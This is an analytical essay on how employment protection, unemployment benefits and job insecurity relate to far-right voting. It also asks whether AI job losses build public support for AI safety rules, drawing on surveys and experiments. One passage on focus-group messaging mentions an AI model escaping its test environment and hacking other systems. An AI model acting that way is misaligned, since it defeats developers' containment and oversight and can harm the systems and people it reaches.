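Education tends to make people oppose redistribution, whereas an insecure job makes them favour it. *Welfare state policies and far right party support* (Vlandas and Halikiopoulou, 2022) cites research in which insecurity often had a stronger effect than education. Graduates who cannot find permanent jobs because of AI might therefore want more redistribution than graduates usually do.

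*Does unemployment matter?* (Vlandas and Halikiopoulou, 2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses the theory to predict how labour policies affect the far-right vote. When unemployment rises, outsiders lose their income, and benefits replace part of it. Insiders become afraid for their jobs, and strict dismissal rules should reduce that fear. Both policies should therefore weaken the link between unemployment and far-right voting.

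The prediction about dismissal rules is less certain, because the rules make people less likely to lose a job but also less likely to find one. In the seven-country study of earnings after job loss, Spaniards lost their jobs less often than Danes, but their earnings fell far more when they did. Multiplying the yearly risk of job loss by the fall in earnings five years later gives an expected loss of about 0.6% of earnings in Spain and 0.3% in Denmark, so Spanish workers arguably had more reason to fear losing a job.

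### Benefits, dismissal rules and the far right in 24 countries

Vlandas and Halikiopoulou tested their predictions on national elections in 14 western and 10 eastern European countries between 1991 and 2013. On average, unemployment had no clear link with the far-right vote. Higher unemployment went with more far-right votes only in countries where benefits replaced a small share of lost wages. Benefits were also directly linked to the far-right vote, which was about 1.6 points lower when they replaced an extra 10 percentage points of a worker's wage.

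The results for dismissal rules were much less consistent. Strict rules had no average effect on the far-right vote and did not generally weaken its link with unemployment. After 2007, unemployment was associated with more far-right votes where the rules were either very loose or very strict. The result for very strict rules seems to come from several eastern European countries, including Slovakia and Lithuania. Strict rules weakened the link as predicted only in countries with few foreign-born residents, possibly because voters elsewhere blame immigrants for their insecurity, however well the law protects their jobs. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou describe the results for dismissal rules as speculative at best.

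Even the finding that generous benefits weaken the effect of unemployment is less secure than it first appears. It comes from comparing different countries, and it disappears when only changes within each country are analysed. Countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, including their party systems. The direct link between benefits and a lower far-right vote, however, still appears in the within-country analysis.

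Vlandas and Halikiopoulou's follow-up study in 2022 looked at individual voters, using seven rounds of a European survey from 2002 to 2014. It distinguishes policies that compensate people for economic losses, such as unemployment benefits, from policies that make those losses less likely, such as dismissal rules and minimum wages. They report that both kinds broadly reduced far-right voting among people at high risk. This result is more favourable to protection than their earlier one, but it generalises across several policies and groups, so it is weak evidence for dismissal rules in particular.

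### Whether compensation changed the votes of exposed workers

*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 rounds of an international survey to compare countries that had responded to industrial decline with early retirement benefits, more public services or labour market regulation. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Compensation made little difference to this pattern. Where spending and regulation did matter, they increased both kinds of voting among the affected workers.

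Gingrich and the two Vlandas and Halikiopoulou studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether governments can reduce support for the populist right by protecting or compensating workers. This may be partly because they studied different people. Unemployment benefits help people who have lost their jobs, but many workers exposed to automation are still employed and would not receive them. The policies also differ, since early retirement is available only to older workers.

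*Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary of Gingrich's article by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), offers a second explanation, which is that losing income pushes voters to the left, while losing status pushes them to the populist right. Early retirement might replace most of a clerk's salary without restoring the status that came with the job.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. If governments spent most on compensation where industrial decline was worst, high spending would coincide with high populist voting even if the spending reduced that vote. None of these studies can rule this out, because governments do not choose their labour policies at random. Together, the studies give some reason to think that generous unemployment benefits limit far-right support among people who lose their jobs, but much less reason to think that strict dismissal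 rules do.

### Job loss, fear and local decline

Losing a job, worrying about losing one, and living where others have lost theirs can each change how people vote, and dismissal rules affect the three differently.

| Reason for a political response | Person in the town | What strict dismissal rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Temporary clerk | Prevent or delay dismissals of permanent staff, but do not stop temporary contracts from expiring |
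| Fearing to lose a job | Permanent clerk | Make dismissal less likely, but also make another job harder to find |
| Living where others have lost work | Teacher | Slow the losses at most |

Fear of losing status, rather than job loss itself, may be what drives people to the radical right. IFOW, summarising one study of automation, reports that radical-right parties gained mainly from people who felt at risk of moving down in society, not from those who were already poor or jobless. Most of these votes came from mainstream right-wing parties. IFOW's *The declining middle* describes similar findings by Thomas Kurer, who followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over time. He found that people in routine jobs turned to the populist right because they saw their status declining, not because of hardship.

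Fear of losing a job seems to affect votes differently from fear of losing status. *Job Insecurity and Vote for Radical Parties* used surveys in France, Germany, Greece and Spain and found that people who felt insecure in their jobs were generally more likely to support the radical left, but not the radical right. Being unemployed or on a temporary contract mostly had no clear link with how people voted.

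A permanent insurance clerk who is hard to dismiss may still lose status if the job changes from settling claims to checking an AI system's decisions. Dismissal rules can reduce the clerk's fear of unemployment but do little about this loss of status. If these studies are right, strict rules might do more to limit support for the radical left than for the radical right.

Local decline can change votes even among people whose own jobs are safe. Hays, Lim and Spoon cite earlier research that found individuals harmed by globalisation were no more likely than others to support right-wing populism or closing the economy to trade, but people in regions exposed to trade were. Because office jobs are widely spread, AI might affect voters in more towns than robots did.

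Of the three, employment protection most directly reduces fear of dismissal, but only among people with permanent contracts. It also prevents some job losses. The temporary clerk and the teacher would gain more from benefits, training and new local employers.

### What votes reveal about demand for rules on technology

Most of these studies measure which party people chose. Colantone and Stanig consider this better than asking about attitudes, because supporting one party means giving up what the others offer. But each party offers many policies, so someone who votes for the radical right after their factory installs robots may want tariffs, less immigration or a different government, and may have no view on robots.

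Researchers can check this more directly for trade, because legislators vote on specific trade bills. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that import competition made members of the US Congress more likely to support protectionist bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Party results alone would not have shown this, because the Republicans gained seats and their party had endorsed free trade since the 1950s.

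Surveys can also show which policies people want. Owen (2020) used international data from 1995 to 2016 and found that workers in routine jobs were more likely to favour trade protection and redistribution. Neither policy regulates technology, though automation was one of the threats to their jobs.

Voters may also blame the wrong cause. American areas that added more robots between 1993 and 2007 were more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, according to research described by Brookings. Trump promised to bring back manufacturing jobs, which would not help much if robots then did the work. A study of that election by Frey and co-authors suggests that many voters probably did not recognise the true causes of their concerns, according to IFOW's summary. Yet the same study cites a Pew Research Center survey that found extensive support for restricting the industrial use of machines, a preference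 that the election results could not have shown.

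## How labour rules may affect support for AI safety measures

A claims clerk who loses a job to AI may want the government to act, but the system that replaced the clerk works well. Safety tests of whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, or whether its developer can keep control of it, would not bring the job back.

AI safety measures are rules that address dangers from AI systems themselves. They include mandatory testing, licensing, incident reporting, liability and limits on development. Labour-protection measures address AI's effects on workers. Voters who are angry about jobs might support both kinds of measure, or only labour protection.

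| Measure | Effect on the clerk | Effect on dangers from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice before dismissal | More time to look for work while still paid | None |
| Tax on automation | The insurer may replace the clerk later | Slight, through lower demand for AI |
| Mandatory testing of new models | None, unless testing delays the system the insurer would buy | Could reveal dangerous abilities before release |
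| Limits on developing more capable AI | May delay replacement by future systems | More time to find and fix problems |

Limits on development could appeal to both the clerk and someone worried about losing control of AI. Testing rules offer the clerk much less.

No published study appears to have tested whether employment protection changes support for AI safety measures, so any link is an inference. Job losses would lead people to support safety rules only if they noticed the losses, blamed AI, cared enough to act or vote on the issue, wanted regulation, and wanted it to cover safety. If half the people who reached each step took it, only about 31 people in a town of 1,000 would take all five. Many of the others might still want safety rules for reasons unrelated to jobs.

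### Noticing job losses and blaming AI

The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Fewer worry about their own work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Most workers in both groups are employed at will and are easy to dismiss, so the gap probably reflects politics or differences in their jobs more than dismissal law.

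Large layoffs attract public notice and the kind of headlines that hiring freezes rarely produce. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 posts on one day in April 2026 and cited their investment in AI. Cutting staff to pay for AI differs from replacing them with AI, but the public may well see both as AI taking jobs.

People who do notice job losses may blame something other than automation. *Misattributed blame* argues that people whose jobs are threatened by automation often blame globalisation and demand policies that do little for them. This seems hard to correct. In three experiments described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation, but this neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for preparing workers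 for new technology.

People may blame AI for job cuts more readily now because so many have used it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read any of the study's political messages, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. Some of them might blame AI for job cuts it did not cause.

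### How much voters care

In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). AI ranked much higher in a later poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put it among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Concern may have grown between the two polls, or people may consider AI a minor problem today but a serious one in five years. Job loss and loss of human control over AI were both common fears in the later poll.

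People who worry about automation and AI do not necessarily act on it. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 64% of people who had not read a political message wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but about 3% signed.

AI was a campaign issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026).

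Job loss was Americans' most widely shared concern before the election. Verasight found that 78% shared it, with little variation between groups. Both parties' voters favoured some regulation, but Democrats wanted considerably more. A candidate could therefore raise jobs with almost any audience but safety rules mainly with a sympathetic one, so it is hard to tell from the election results which issue voters responded to.

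Some polls have the same problem because they combine the two subjects in one question. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Someone who wants generous severance but has never thought about model testing could answer yes.

### Experiments on job fears and policy

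Comparing worried and unworried people cannot show that worry changes their policy views, because the two groups differ in other ways. Several researchers have therefore changed what randomly chosen people read or think about and then asked which policies they support.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed about 3,100 people in Spain before ChatGPT's release. They asked a random group of respondents three neutral questions about how technology was affecting their work. The questions made this group somewhat more supportive of slowing the adoption of workplace technology, but not more supportive of higher unemployment benefits or more social services.

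Within that group, the most worried people were 28 percentage points more likely to support slower adoption than the least worried, after allowing for differences such as income and occupation. Worry made no clear difference to support for benefits. But few Spaniards were worried at the time. Among people who had not answered the questions, 66% wanted technology to spread faster at work and fewer than 5% wanted it to spread more slowly.

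*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt. Slowing AI adoption at work is meant to protect jobs, which is different from slowing AI development, as some safety advocates want to do. For example, an insurer could postpone its AI claims system for five years while developers kept building more powerful models.

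Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could increase demand for such policies. They showed people a statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Seeing this version increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

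The effect on specific policies was much less clear. People who read the pessimistic statement were more willing to tax robots than people who read an optimistic one. The study combined support for stronger regulation of AI and social media with support for breaking up big technology companies, and this combined measure rose slightly after any statement, including the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Its effects on policy views had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

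Making job loss seem closer also had little effect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment, but not support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

Two other experiments suggest that information about AI and jobs can affect support for regulating AI. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) found modest effects on average, but strong ones among people who knew more about technology. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies,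 including automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Watching software settle a claim might influence a claims clerk more than reading a forecast about jobs in general.

Learning about AI does not always make people want more restrictions. In Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), British adults who used generative AI became more positive about it and felt at no greater risk, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation, which reduced their worries and moved their policy views in opposite directions depending on what they already believed.

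None of these studies reports a separate result for mandatory testing, licensing or limits on developing more capable models. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, measures support for AI regulation separately from support for redistribution. It could show whether beliefs about AI's economic effects change support for regulation more than support for redistribution, or the reverse, although an index of AI regulation may combine labour and safety rules.

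### From regulation to safety

People support safety rules when researchers ask about them directly. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in three ways, including whether they aimed to promote innovation or protect public safety. People chose the proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

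The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. A clerk who expects to lose a job to AI might be in the last group. But support for regulating AI did not differ by occupation, although AI threatens some occupations far more than others. Job fears may be widespread enough to hide any difference, as Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, or people may want regulation mostly for other reasons.

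The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" could mean either protection from unfair software or protection from a model that escapes human control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked more directly about advanced AI. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its poll offered several regulatory options without showing that voters would give up anything for the one they chose.

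Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in February 2026, American voters consistently preferred safety rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. Support for these rules is therefore already broad, and job losses may affect how strongly people press for them more than whether they support them.

### Country patterns and dismissal rules

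Worry about AI does not follow the OECD's scores for how strict countries' dismissal rules are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all 25, IT-Online reports. Italy's dismissal rules are among the strictest, and America's are the loosest.

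Fear of losing one's own job has no simple relationship to labour rules either. In a survey by S&P Global (2026), about half of internet users in the United States and China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in South Korea and India. South Korea has stricter dismissal rules than the United States, so easy dismissal is not the only source of this fear.

Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety over innovation in Britain, Germany and the United States, although Germany's dismissal rules are stricter than those of the other two. The preference was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was small enough that it could be due to chance, even though Chinese support for regulating AI in general was among the highest. Income and hopes for economic growth may explain these differences better than dismissal law.

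Trust in government also varies between countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Low trust could push Americans towards courts, state laws or private standards, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not affect support for regulating AI.

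### Four possible effects of labour rules

#### Visible layoffs and support for all AI regulation

Loose dismissal rules make large, fast layoffs more likely, and these might turn people against AI in general. If so, support for model testing should rise along with support for severance pay. This idea fits the United States, where layoffs have been public, pessimism about jobs is growing and support for safety rules is strong. But Germans prefer safety to innovation about as strongly as Americans do, even though Germany has far fewer sudden layoffs, and the experiments mostly found that news about jobs changed people's worries more than their policy preferences.

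Reading a forecast is a much weaker experience than watching a local employer dismiss 500 people, so the experiments do not rule out a large effect from actual layoffs. But they make it unlikely that general warnings about job loss will be enough to build support for AI safety measures.

#### Secure workers and urgency

Protected workers might care less about AI because they are harder to dismiss. A permanent clerk in Milan could read about American layoffs without expecting to lose their own job. Younger colleagues on temporary contracts would have more reason to worry, but they have less influence in many unions and are less likely to vote.

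Battiston and colleagues' results count somewhat against this. Demand for intervention and the effects of the statements were similar in the United States, Germany and Italy. The statements also did not make people more worried about their own jobs, which suggests that people were responding to what AI might do to the economy as a whole. A permanent contract does not protect the worker's children or neighbours, so it may do little to reduce concern about the wider economy.

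Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 people in the United States, Britain, India and Denmark, which has a flexicurity system. American and British workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danes thought the reverse. Danes may trust their institutions to look after society but still expect to lose something personally. Of the Danish workers whom Jacobs could classify, 19% valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, compared with 38% in the United States. Unemployment benefits cannot replace the purpose or company that other workers value most.

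None of these surveys reports support for AI regulation separately for permanent and temporary workers, so the idea that secure workers feel less urgency remains a guess.

#### Labour law as an outlet

Where strong labour institutions already exist, people may first take to them their concerns about losing work to AI. German workers can turn to their works council, and Chinese workers can cite the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings. Workers who can already address job losses this way may have less reason to press for new AI laws.

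China fits this idea, since its citizens strongly support regulating AI but hardly favour safety over innovation. But its government also controls public debate and promotes AI as a source of growth, so the court rulings probably explain little of that attitude. Spain fits less well, because the worried workers in Gallego and colleagues' study wanted to slow the technology itself despite the country's fairly strict labour law.

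The American response to fears about AI also includes a lot of labour law. New York and California responded with rules on layoff notices, which place no obligations on AI developers. Fears about job losses can therefore lead to labour measures even where existing employment protection is weak.

*Dealing with Technological Change* (Busemeyer and Tober, 2023), which covers 24 OECD countries, offers the closest evidence on institutions. It found that people who thought technology put their jobs at high risk had similar social policy preferences across different welfare states. If the same applies to AI regulation, national labour rules may shape opinion most while job losses are still small, and matter less as more people feel threatened.

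#### Slow adoption and competitiveness

Strict dismissal rules probably slow AI adoption somewhat, which could lead governments to weaken AI rules to catch up. The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems, including software that helps choose whom to dismiss, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for employment software, citing late technical standards and the burden on business.

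This delay is weak evidence that dismissal law led to looser AI rules. The missing standards would have caused companies trouble however easily they could dismiss staff. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, although Swedish firms are among the EU's heaviest users of AI. The delay also left in place the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for the most serious risks.

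Politicians also make the competitiveness argument in the United States, where dismissal is easiest and AI companies are strongest. According to Change Research, President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have argued that regulation could cause America to lose its lead over China. Politicians can therefore push for looser AI rules whether their country is ahead or behind, though most American voters do not share that aim.

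### Whether linking jobs and safety helps

Some campaigners want to use concern about jobs to build support for AI safety rules. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour this approach, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about human extinction did worst. The researchers conclude that everyday concerns can make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules on its most serious risks too.

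A campaign can also use concern about jobs to introduce AI safety. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which both conservatives and liberals responded well to a three-part story. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Because everyone heard about several problems, the result does not show how much the part about jobs contributed.

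Linking job loss to AI safety could also divert attention from safety. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who do want political action may be satisfied with policies other than AI safety measures. According to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss. A legislator who offered a jobs guarantee could address most of the anger over jobs without voting for any testing of AI models.

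Treating AI as a workplace issue may also weaken demand for public oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred government authority to company self-regulation for AI used in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI used in the workplace. If a campaign relies on forecasts of mass unemployment that turn out wrong, voters may become more sceptical of its other warnings.

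The case for linking jobs and AI safety is probably stronger in the United States than in countries with strict labour rules. American workers have few established ways to negotiate over AI, so a new AI law is one of the few ways to address both their concerns and those of safety campaigners. In Germany, unions and works councils can bargain over the insurer's claims system without a change to AI law, but they have no say in how the developer tests its next model.
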